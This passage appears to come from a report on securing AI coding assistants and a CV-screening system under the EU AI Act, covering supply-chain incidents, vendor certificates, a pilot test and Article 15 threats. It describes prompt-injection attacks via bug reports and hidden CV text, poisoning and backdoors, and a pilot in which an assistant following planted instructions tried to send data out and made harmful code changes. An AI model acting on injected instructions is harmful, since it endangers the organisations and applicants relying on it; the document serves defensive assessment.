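Plugin marketplaces try to prevent changes after review by tying each reviewed plugin to one exact version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four coding agents requested that version but never checked that they had received it, so a plugin's owner could substitute malicious code. A single check after the download fixes this. Anthropic and OpenAI had added the check by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google declined because it was retiring the affected product. Tying plugins to exact versions is still worthwhile, but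 the consultant has to test that the assistant enforces it.

No setting protects a company if an attacker alters the assistant itself. In July 2025 this happened to Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token in the build system whose overly broad permissions let an attacker add malicious code to the official release. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the code was a data-wiping instruction, and the extension had more than 964,000 installs. A syntax error kept the code from running. AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version.

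The attacker who broke into Cursor's systems in 2026 used a stolen credential to place tampered copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users received one. Companies that waited three days before installing updates, as PyPI suggests for software packages, would have avoided them. Three days might not have been long enough to avoid the malicious version of Amazon Q, which came out on 17 July, because AWS didn't publish its bulletin until 23 July. The consultant recommends waiting seven days, except for urgent security fixes.

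A vendor's advisories are an incomplete record of its product's security flaws. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed one flaw in three days but closed the report as "informative". A vendor with few advisories may have a safer product or may publish less.

### What a vendor's certificates are worth

Vendors usually answer a security questionnaire with a folder of documents. The documents are useful, but they provide much more evidence about the vendor than about the assistant.

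| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | An outside auditor tested whether the vendor's controls worked over a period of months | Whether the assistant resists injected instructions; controls at suppliers that the report excludes |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor has a system for managing information security, and an outside body audits it | Anything outside the stated scope; how well the product withstands attack |
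| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a similar system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether the product passed any particular security test |
| Penetration-test summary | Outside testers attacked the product or service | Often the version, the time spent, the methods and the flaws that remain |
| System card | The model's developer tested the model and published results, sometimes including prompt injection | The editor, connectors and approval prompts around the model; later model versions |

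The consultant asks for the full SOC 2 report because the summary omits the controls that failed, the suppliers the auditor left out and the controls the customer must operate. The scope statement is the most important part of an ISO certificate, since the certificate may cover only an office or department that has nothing to do with the assistant.

A penetration test is much more informative if the vendor reveals what the testers were allowed to attack. Cursor's *Security and compliance documents* lists a penetration test report, but Cursor's *Security* offers only an executive summary, so a buyer should ask which one is available. A system card has a different weakness, because a good result for one model doesn't apply to another, and many assistants let developers switch between models.

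Cursor offers a SOC 2 Type II report, has outside firms test its security at least once a year and reviews its suppliers annually, yet the theft began with a key that a supplier had exposed. The auditors didn't necessarily make a mistake, since controls can work as described and still miss one key, and an annual review is too infrequent to catch a key that leaks the week after. A company that stores sensitive code can reasonably require such documents, but they aren't sufficient grounds for approving a vendor.

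### Testing a pilot

Twenty developers use the assistant for four weeks, on company accounts and on projects without customer data. On separate machines, the consultant sets up 12 test projects in which files, bug reports or web pages contain hostile instructions. The consultant runs the assistant ten times on each project, in the proposed container with automatic approval. The projects contain fake credentials that raise an alarm if anyone uses them.

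In 9 of the 120 runs (7.5%), the assistant attempts something it shouldn't. Eight of these runs are from two projects where the instruction arrives in a bug report from outside the company. The risk is concentrated in one connector, so the average would be a poor basis for the decision. The container's network limits block every attempt to send data out, but in two runs the assistant also makes a harmful change to the code, which the container allows and only a human reviewer can catch.

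The consultant also tests the settings. Copilot's business plan can exclude chosen files from prompts, and the constructed assistant has a similar feature. That feature keeps excluded files out of searches, but the assistant can still open them with a command. The company therefore has to remove credentials from its projects rather than rely on the exclusion list.

### The cost of refusal

If the company refuses, some of the 60 developers with personal accounts will keep using them, perhaps on their own laptops, where the company has no logs and no control over the settings. Security consultants often use this as an argument for approval, but approval also leads people who weren't using an assistant to start using one.

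Suppose that 30 developers would continue with personal accounts after a refusal. After an approval, 5 would do so and 195 would use company accounts. If a company account carries a fraction f of the yearly leak risk of a personal account, approval leads to fewer leaks only when

195f + 5 < 30

f < 25/195 ≈ 0.13

A company account would have to be about eight times safer. Better data terms and enforced settings help, but the model is just as vulnerable to injected instructions, so an eightfold improvement is far from certain. Unapproved use alone doesn't justify approval here, so the assistant's own benefits have to justify it.

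The developers in the pilot estimate that the assistant saves them two hours a week each, or 390 hours a week for 195 people. Such estimates tend to be generous, but even a quarter of that would be nearly 100 hours a week, enough to cover the cost of the licences and the extra code review. The consultant leaves the system that signs and publishes the company's software out of the approval, because the case is weaker where one bad change could reach every customer.

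### The sample decision

The consultant keeps the decision to one page so that developers will read it. Its risk scores use the CV company's scale.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Developers may use the assistant for 12 months to write, explain and test code in projects without customer data or working credentials. |
| Excluded uses | Personal accounts; the system that signs and publishes releases; judging developers' performance from session records, which could bring the tool under the AI Act's high-risk rules. |
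| Data conditions | The administrator enforces the strictest storage mode. The contract bars training on company code and sets retention periods. Staff never send credentials to the vendor's support team. |
| Action conditions | Developers approve each action by hand on their laptops. Automatic approval is available only in containers without credentials and with a short list of network addresses. |
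| Connector conditions | The company runs five connectors at fixed versions. The bug-report connector supplies only reports written by staff. |
| Other conditions | A person who didn't prompt the assistant reviews each change. Updates wait seven days, except for urgent security fixes. |
| Residual risk | A reviewer misses a harmful change: 3 × 3 = 9, medium. The vendor or its supplier leaks code: 2 × 4 = 8, medium. An attacker tampers with the assistant: 2 × 4 = 8, medium. |
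| Owner | The head of engineering accepts these risks. The security team checks the settings monthly and can suspend all accounts. |
| Review triggers | A new model or agent feature; a change in data terms or suppliers; a security incident at the vendor; a serious flaw without a fix for 14 days; a request for another connector; the end of the 12 months. |

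## The AI Act's high-risk rules applied to the CV-screening system

The accounting company can keep its coding assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk rules by not using it to judge staff, but the company that sells the CV-screening system cannot avoid them, because its product exists to rank applicants. From 2 December 2027, the rules will require much of the security work that the seller has so far done voluntarily, along with documents that an authority can ask to see.

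### Classifying the system

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. These include recruitment, in particular systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted from the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, describes a tool that does the same job as the constructed system. It compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores or a list of the top five candidates. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

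Adding a human reviewer would not change the system's high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on the intended purpose. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt a system from the category.

The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The draft guidelines interpret these conditions narrowly, and the ranking model meets none of them.

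| Condition | A use the Commission would exempt | Why the ranking model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's licence against an official register | A score is a judgement about the applicant |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Nobody has assessed the applicant yet |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias | The model scores live applications |
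| Preparatory task | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | The model evaluates a particular person |

Even a ranking tool that met one of these conditions would stay high-risk, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work or reliability. Scoring how well an applicant fits a job is clearly profiling, while sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily, since it may involve no prediction or assessment. The guidelines also describe a less obvious case, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in recruitment decisions. It could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions.

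The Commission would exempt a tool that only organises the information in CVs for recruiters to search. The company's parser and database could qualify only if they were a genuinely separate product that didn't feed the ranking model, because the guidelines treat linked parts that together influence a decision as a single system. The same rule applies to agents that pass work to one another.

A provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It has to write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so an employer can look up which condition for exemption a provider relies on but has to ask the provider for its reasons.

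The Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even in final form, they won't bind the courts, but they leave little room for argument about a ranking tool.

### When an employer becomes a provider

Most employers who buy the system will be deployers, but under Article 25 an employer becomes the provider in three cases. The first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is when it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The third is when it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk.

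Writing a new job description is ordinary use. Connecting the ranking model to an email account so that it can reject applicants by itself is probably a substantial modification, because it removes the human check and allows an injected instruction to trigger emails. An employer that uses the scores to decide whom to lay off changes the intended purpose, even though both purposes are high-risk. The software company's monthly retraining should not count as a substantial modification if the company set limits on the retraining in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

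An employer that takes over the provider's duties knows little about how the software company built the system. The amended Article 25 therefore lists what the original provider must hand over, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The failure modes are the most useful of these for security, since they should include attacks that worked in the company's own tests. The original provider doesn't have to hand over any of this if it clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

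The software company depends on its suppliers in a similar way. Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for the system. The agreement must cover the information, access and help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The company can therefore expect an agreement with the developer of its base model, but not with the maintainers of an open-source library. It has to manage the risk of another incident like LiteLLM's through its own controls, such as pinned versions and a waiting period.

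### Workplace tools that evaluate staff

Annex III also covers AI systems used to make decisions about promotion, dismissal and other terms of work, to allocate tasks according to personal behaviour or traits, and to monitor and evaluate performance. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that clients often ask whether general tools, such as those that draft job adverts and annual reviews, become high-risk when managers use them for staff decisions. It usually answers no, but warns that the line isn't always clear.

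In the European Commission's examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends on what it measures and how those measurements are used. A scheduler that gives the most important shifts to workers with good punctuality and customer ratings is high-risk, as is a law firm's system that allocates work partly by how responsive associates are to email. The high-risk rules don't cover a desk-booking tool or a system that tracks parcels to catch delivery mistakes.

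The coding assistant isn't high-risk, because its vendor sells it for writing code. If the accounting company began to rank its 200 developers by their session records, it would give the assistant a high-risk purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the same applies when a single manager pastes an employee's work into a chatbot and asks for a rating, since the manager hasn't changed the product. An employer would be unwise to rely on that distinction, and could more easily forbid the practice.

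### What the duties produce

The table lists the duties that affect security, with the document or control that each would produce in the CV case.

| Article | Who is responsible | Document or control |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Software company and employer | Training for staff, with a record of it |
| 9, risk management | Software company | The threat model, with harm to applicants added and a decision on each residual risk |
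| 10, data governance | Software company | Records of where CVs and hiring decisions came from; checks for errors and bias |
| 11, technical documentation | Software company | A file on the system's design, data, tests and security measures |
| 12, logs | Software company | An automatic record of scores, model versions and overrides |
| 13, instructions | Software company | A manual that states the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and security |
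| 14, human oversight | Software company | A dashboard on which recruiters can check and override a score |
| 15, cybersecurity | Software company | Controls against attacks, with test results |
| 17, quality management | Software company | Written procedures for testing, changes, suppliers and incidents |
| 26, deployers' duties | Employer | Trained reviewers, monitoring, stored logs, notices to applicants |
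| 27, fundamental rights assessment | Some employers | A written assessment of how the system could affect applicants' rights |
| 43, conformity assessment | Software company | A self-assessment and a signed declaration |
| 72, monitoring | Software company | A plan for collecting data on the system in use |
| 73, incident reports | Software company | A reporting procedure with deadlines |

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires a continuous process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In its threat model, the company rated the impact of hidden instructions as low because an interview follows. The interview protects the employer but not the applicant who lost the place, so the company has to rate harm to applicants separately. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider set beforehand. If the company decides that no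 more than 0.1% of doctored CVs may succeed, its consultants' 300 failed attacks are not enough evidence.

**Data governance.** Article 10 requires providers to document the origin and preparation of their data, and to make the data as free of errors as possible for its purpose. A record of which recruiter made each decision helps meet these requirements, and also helps against deliberate poisoning, which the article does not mention. Article 4a, which the 2026 law moved out of Article 10 and extended to deployers, permits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Whoever uses the data must pseudonymise it, restrict access, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The company has to add this dataset to its list of assets, because it is a new target for attackers and few others would do as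 much damage if they leaked.

The technical file must describe the security measures, any pre-trained models from other organisations, and the tests, with dated and signed reports. The file would help an attacker, so it also belongs on the asset list. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The 2026 law extended this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

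Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, but it doesn't require protection against tampering, which the company needs if a recruiter might deny changing a ranking. The software company and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs is not enough to investigate a recruiter who has submitted doctored CVs for a year, although data protection law also limits how long a company can keep the logs.

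**Instructions and oversight.** Under Article 13, the company must state in the manual the tested and expected levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could reduce them. A careful company would give the number of attacks, the kind of attacker and the upper bound on the success rate. It would also have to warn employers that the model handles two-column CVs badly, which was information worth hiding under the threat model. The company can describe this weakness without publishing the CVs that exploit it.

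Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. The dashboard could show the original CV beside the text that the model received. A recruiter would then see a sentence that is invisible in the original. This only helps with CVs that somebody opens, and a recruiter with 500 applications will probably open only the top ten.

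**Quality management.** Article 17 requires written procedures in proportion to the provider's size. One of them should cover exceptions, because LiteLLM had relaxed its rule for approving releases in the week of its second compromise.

Under Article 26, employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and tell workers and their representatives before using one on staff.

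Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that screens CVs with AI must therefore assess the effects on fundamental rights, but a clothing retailer need not. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a method that the Commission wrote for EU-funded AI researchers. For each right, the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels, without numeric scores or averages across rights. This avoids the main objection to the company's own scoring table, and mild effects on some rights can't offset a severe effect on another.

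Article 43 lets the provider of a recruitment system carry out the conformity assessment itself. The provider checks its procedures and technical file against the requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. No outside body has to attack the product first. Perplexity and Meta, which hired consultants, went further in this respect than the Act requires of a recruitment system's provider.

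Article 72 requires a monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. The company's plan could include its library of old attacks and an alert for sudden jumps in scores. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

Article 73 requires the company to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. In recruitment, a serious incident is usually a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. One applicant gaining an interview with a hidden instruction probably doesn't qualify, but a backdoor that ranked applicants of one ethnicity lower would. McHire is a borderline case because the flaw was in an ordinary login and interface, not in the chatbot. EU data protection law separately requires most leaks of personal data to be reported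 within 72 hours. A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The company should therefore save a copy of a compromised model before rolling back to an earlier one.

**AI literacy.** Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures that support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A sensible start would be a session showing recruiters how a doctored CV affects its score.

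**Fines.** For most duties of providers and deployers, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, under the 2026 law, small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. A software company with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000, and a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million at most €3.6 million. These maximums do not apply to Article 4, so the penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends mainly on national law.

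A national authority would supervise the CV company. If the base model's developer sold its own screening system, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that system instead.

### The threat list and Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) contains the main security requirement. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Technical solutions for weaknesses specific to AI must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The next table compares this wording with the nine threats the company first identified and the tenth it added after studying McHire.

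| Threat | Closest wording in Article 15(5) | What the wording leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Whether a model that follows an instruction has made a "mistake" |
| Hostile file takes over the parser | Exploiting system vulnerabilities | Little, if the parser is part of the AI system |
| Harmful link in a summary | Altering outputs | Whether the flaw is in the model or the dashboard |
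| Tampered base model | Model poisoning | Whether it covers a model that a company uses without further training |
| Stolen administrator account | Altering use | Whether copying data alters anything |
| Manipulated recruiter feedback | Data poisoning | Whether a recruiter is an "unauthorised third party" |
| Extraction of applicants' data through the model | Confidentiality attacks | Little |
| Flood of enormous documents | Altering performance | Whether sending too much exploits a "vulnerability" |
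| Recruiter denies changing a ranking | None | Whether Article 12's logs must cover it |
| User reads another employer's records | None | Whether reading without altering is covered at all |

Prompt injection, the threat with the highest likelihood on the company's list, is not among the attacks the Act names, but "adversarial examples" probably covers it. From the employer's point of view, a top score for an unsuitable applicant is a mistake, and the text in the CV caused it. This holds even though the term developed around image classifiers and a model that follows a hidden instruction is behaving as trained. The listed attacks are also a minimum, since the solutions "shall include" measures against them. Even if prompt injection were not on the list, it would still be an attempt to alter the system's outputs. That attempt is probably "unauthorised", because an applicant has permission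 to upload a CV but not to steer the ranking.

The wording fits insiders less well. A recruiter who feeds false decisions into the retraining data has an account and permission to record decisions. But the sentence on data poisoning is not limited to third parties, so the company should assume it covers recruiters.

A larger gap concerns attackers who only read data. After McHire, the threat at the top of the company's list was a user opening another employer's records, which does not alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The phrase "confidentiality attacks" might cover this, but it appears in a sentence about weaknesses specific to AI, and a missing permission check is an ordinary weakness. Recital 76, in the Act's explanatory introduction, refers more broadly to attempts to compromise a system's security properties, but recitals help courts to interpret a law and cannot create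 duties on their own. EU data protection law requires security for personal data, so the company has to fix the permission check whatever Article 15 means. Its Article 15 file could still look complete without mentioning the flaw that exposed McHire's applicants.

### "Robustness", "cybersecurity" and "appropriate"

Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for a model's ability to cope with both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the Act as separating the two. Article 15(4) on robustness and Article 15(5) on cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, but on their reading the first concerns unintended errors and faults and the second concerns attacks.

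By this reading, a two-column CV that confuses the ranking model is a robustness problem, but the same CV is a cybersecurity problem if the applicant chose the layout to exploit the weakness. The company usually can't tell whether the applicant did this deliberately, and the same fix would solve both problems.

The distinction still matters because the two paragraphs set different standards. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whereas security solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Taken literally, this requires more protection against accidents than against attackers, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. The paragraph on errors also requires organisational measures, while the one on attacks mentions only technical solutions. Yet a forgotten test account exposed McHire, and an unrevoked key led to LiteLLM's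 second compromise. The provider's duty to prevent such lapses lies elsewhere, mainly in the procedures that Article 17 requires.

Nolte and colleagues also criticise the lack of a clear measure for an "appropriate" level of robustness or cybersecurity. Suppose the company's tests rule out a success rate above 1% for hidden instructions. That may be appropriate for an employer with ten applicants per job whose recruiters read every CV, but it may not be for one with hundreds of applicants, because at least one success becomes likely if enough of them try. The Act sets no threshold. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not mention cybersecurity.

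Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers medical devices, lifts and exam scoring. A fixed threshold would also soon become outdated, given how quickly attackers have improved since 2025. But a provider that assesses itself against an undefined level has an incentive to choose a low one. Harmonised standards, written at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the missing detail.

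### How the Cyber Resilience Act can count

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Among other duties, manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access, provide security updates and keep a bill of materials. Some high-risk AI systems are subject to both this regulation and the AI Act.

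Such a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration under that law shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. The 2026 amendments copied this rule into Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact.

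An ordinary software security assessment, such as a scan of the code for known vulnerabilities, is not enough to earn this credit. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment should also consider attempts to alter the AI system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The credit covers only cybersecurity, so the provider still has to show accuracy and robustness under the AI Act.

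This rule may not help the CV company. Recruiters and applicants use its system through a web browser, and the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers online services only when they support a product, such as an installed app. If the company released a mobile app that depended on its servers, the Act could cover both the app and the servers. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for Annex III.

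### The new dates and existing systems

Sources give different dates for the law that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) refers to changes made in May, presumably meaning the political agreement. The official dates appear in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal, which publishes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 June, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, the date in the law's title. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

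For the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the start date of the high-risk rules has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, it has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement formally covers the articles on classification, requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Articles 43, 72 and 73, but these articles concern high-risk systems, and no system is high-risk until the article on classification applies.

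If the software company lawfully launches its system before 2 December 2027, neither the company nor the employers have to follow the high-risk rules unless the design later changes significantly. The law's recitals extend this exemption to further units of the same type and model, so the company could apparently sign up new employers in 2029 without the rules applying. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

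It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change. Orrick describes the test as substantial modification, and the Act's original recitals treat the two ideas as equivalent. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and an old system never had that assessment. Monthly retraining by the same method probably leaves the design unchanged. Switching to a new base model or giving the ranking model tools probably changes it. The rule also discourages companies from improving security, because rebuilding a system to contain prompt injection could bring it under all the high-risk duties, while leaving the design alone would keep it exempt.

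### The arguments over the delay

The European Union justifies the delay mainly by saying that the standards showing providers how to comply were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs more than the benefits justified. The Commission had also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines on classification. According to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the missed deadline played a key role in speeding up the amending law, and more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause.

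The argument has some force for Article 15, because a company that had to decide by August 2026 what "appropriate" security meant might have bought the wrong tests and paid again once the standards arrived. The argument is weaker for logs, provenance records and human oversight, which the CV company could design from the text of the Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have linked the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. The dates are now fixed, which gives companies certainty, but they could face the same problem again if the standards are late.

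The 2026 law moved machinery out of the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. Ståhl and Romani, officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object on behalf of workers. They call this a two-year limbo, in which manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. The driver gets no warning, and no record exists that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

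The new safeguards for machinery are due on the same day as the rules for other Annex I products. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery workers will wait no longer than anyone else under the amended dates, but a year longer than under the original Act. They have reason to worry, given the Commission's record with deadlines.

Their article is mainly about machinery, but the point about records applies to recruitment too. For 16 more months, the AI Act will not guarantee that a log exists to show when a manipulated ranking has pushed an applicant down the list. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they are hard to use without evidence. The exemption for existing systems may harm applicants more than the delay, because it has no end date for private employers.

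## prEN 18282 and ETSI EN 304 223: standards that turn the law into tests

The AI Act never defines an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. One assessor could therefore accept 300 failed attacks on the CV-screening system while another demanded 3,000, and both could defend their reading of the law. A technical standard should narrow such disputes by describing what a provider must examine, which protections it must consider and how it must test them.

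Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into product law and left the technical details to European standards. For high-risk AI, the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries.

### What presumption of conformity gives a provider

After CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the European Commission checks it against its request and the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's 2025 request limits this presumption to the requirements covered by the standards "or parts thereof", so a standard that covers only part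 of Article 15 gives a presumption only for that part.

With a cited standard, the CV company would no longer have to argue from first principles what "appropriate" means. An authority that doubted the system's security would have to show that the company had not followed the standard, or that following it was not enough. The company could ignore the standard, but would then have to describe its own solutions in the technical file and persuade the authority that they were adequate.

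The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a cited standard. The European Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, as it explains in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

### The draft's route from circumstances to documentation

The standard intended for Article 15(5) is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from May 2026 ("pr" means provisional). Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026), sells the full text from €149.80. A free sample contains the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and the contents list. Only the headings of Clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, are public, so any claim here about their content is an inference.

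In the order of the headings, a provider establishes a framework, determines the relevant circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and then threats, works out which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each end with a part on links to the other steps, so the provider will probably have to show which measure addresses which threat, as the CV company already does in its scoring table.

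The draft takes the term "circumstances" from Article 15(5) and defines it as short-term conditions that shape a risk. It uses "environment" for long-term factors. A portal open to the public is part of the CV system's environment, while a job advert that attracts 500 applicants in a week is a circumstance. The same ranking model may therefore need stronger protection at one employer than at another, and a company that serves many employers would be wise to plan for the busiest of them.

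### Twenty-five combinations of attack and measure

Clause 10 pairs each of five classes of attack with five kinds of measure, which gives 25 combinations. All ten terms come from one sentence of Article 15(5). Two of the measures have public definitions. To "detect" is to identify an attack or attempted attack. A "control" limits or contains an attack's consequences over time, whereas the word usually means any protective measure. The other three presumably have their ordinary meanings: to prevent an attack is to stop it, to respond is to react immediately, and to resolve is to remove the cause.

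The table fills in the grid with measures the CV company has adopted or could add. The headings come from the draft, but the measures are only examples.

| Attack class | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Limit the number of training examples from each account | Look for phrases common among one recruiter's hires | Stop the monthly retraining | Delete the bad records and fine-tune again from the base model | Have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked CVs |
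| Model poisoning | Accept only files signed by the developer | Score test CVs with and without suspect phrases | Return to an earlier base model | Replace the base model | Give the model no tools |
| Evasion | Discard text that a human reader could not see | Flag CVs whose visible and extracted text differ | Withhold the score and have a recruiter read the CV | Repair the parser and rerun old attacks | Process one CV at a time |
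| Confidentiality attacks | Remove names and contact details before training | Flag job descriptions that seem designed to extract data | Suspend the account | Retrain without the exposed records | Cap the number of queries |
| Model flaws | Test unusual CV layouts before release | Compare scores across layouts | Warn employers | Correct the parser or retrain | Show the original CV beside the extracted text |

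The company's threat model concentrated on prevention. It had no plan for what to do after someone discovers a manipulated ranking, including how to find the applicants whom the doctored CV had pushed down the list. An empty "respond" column makes that omission obvious. But the scope keeps the Act's qualifier "where appropriate", so a provider can apparently leave some combinations empty.

Some of the draft's definitions are wider than the Act's wording. Article 15(5) describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, while the draft also includes data that a system retrieves or processes in use. The EchoLeak email, which Copilot retrieved, would probably count as data poisoning under the draft. The draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", so it is still unclear whether the definition covers insiders such as a dishonest recruiter.

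### A hidden instruction in a CV, clause by clause

Under clause 6, the company would record that strangers upload files, that hundreds may apply for one job and that recruiters tend to open only the top CVs. It would also list the assets at stake, using a compulsory annex of AI-specific assets. The vulnerability for clause 7 is that the ranking model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text through the same channel. The threat for clause 8 is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. Clause 9 covers the risk and its acceptance, so the company would enter its scores there and explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

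Clause 10 raises the question of how to classify an instruction hidden in text. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes a doctored image better than an added sentence. Its definition of model evasion is broader, covering any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The best fit is indirect prompt injection, which the draft defines as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes. The Act never names this attack. If the final standard keeps the definition, it will matter much less whether a model that follows a hidden instruction has made a "mistake" in the Act's sense.

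The measures against prompt injection are probably in a separate part of clause 10 on generative AI, including language models. Judging by the page numbers, this part is about a page long, and it has no subheadings for the five kinds of measure. Data poisoning gets about two pages and all five subheadings. The part on generative AI may refer back to the grid, but the threat that the company rated most likely could get the least guidance.

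Clause 11 lists five types of test: resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined or red-team tests. The part on adversarial attacks has headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The company might test against one attacker who has never seen the product and another who has rented it to practise on. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", suggests a list of events that call for testing, which would probably include a new base model. The headings do not show whether the attackers in these tests must adapt to the defence, which matters because most defences did badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

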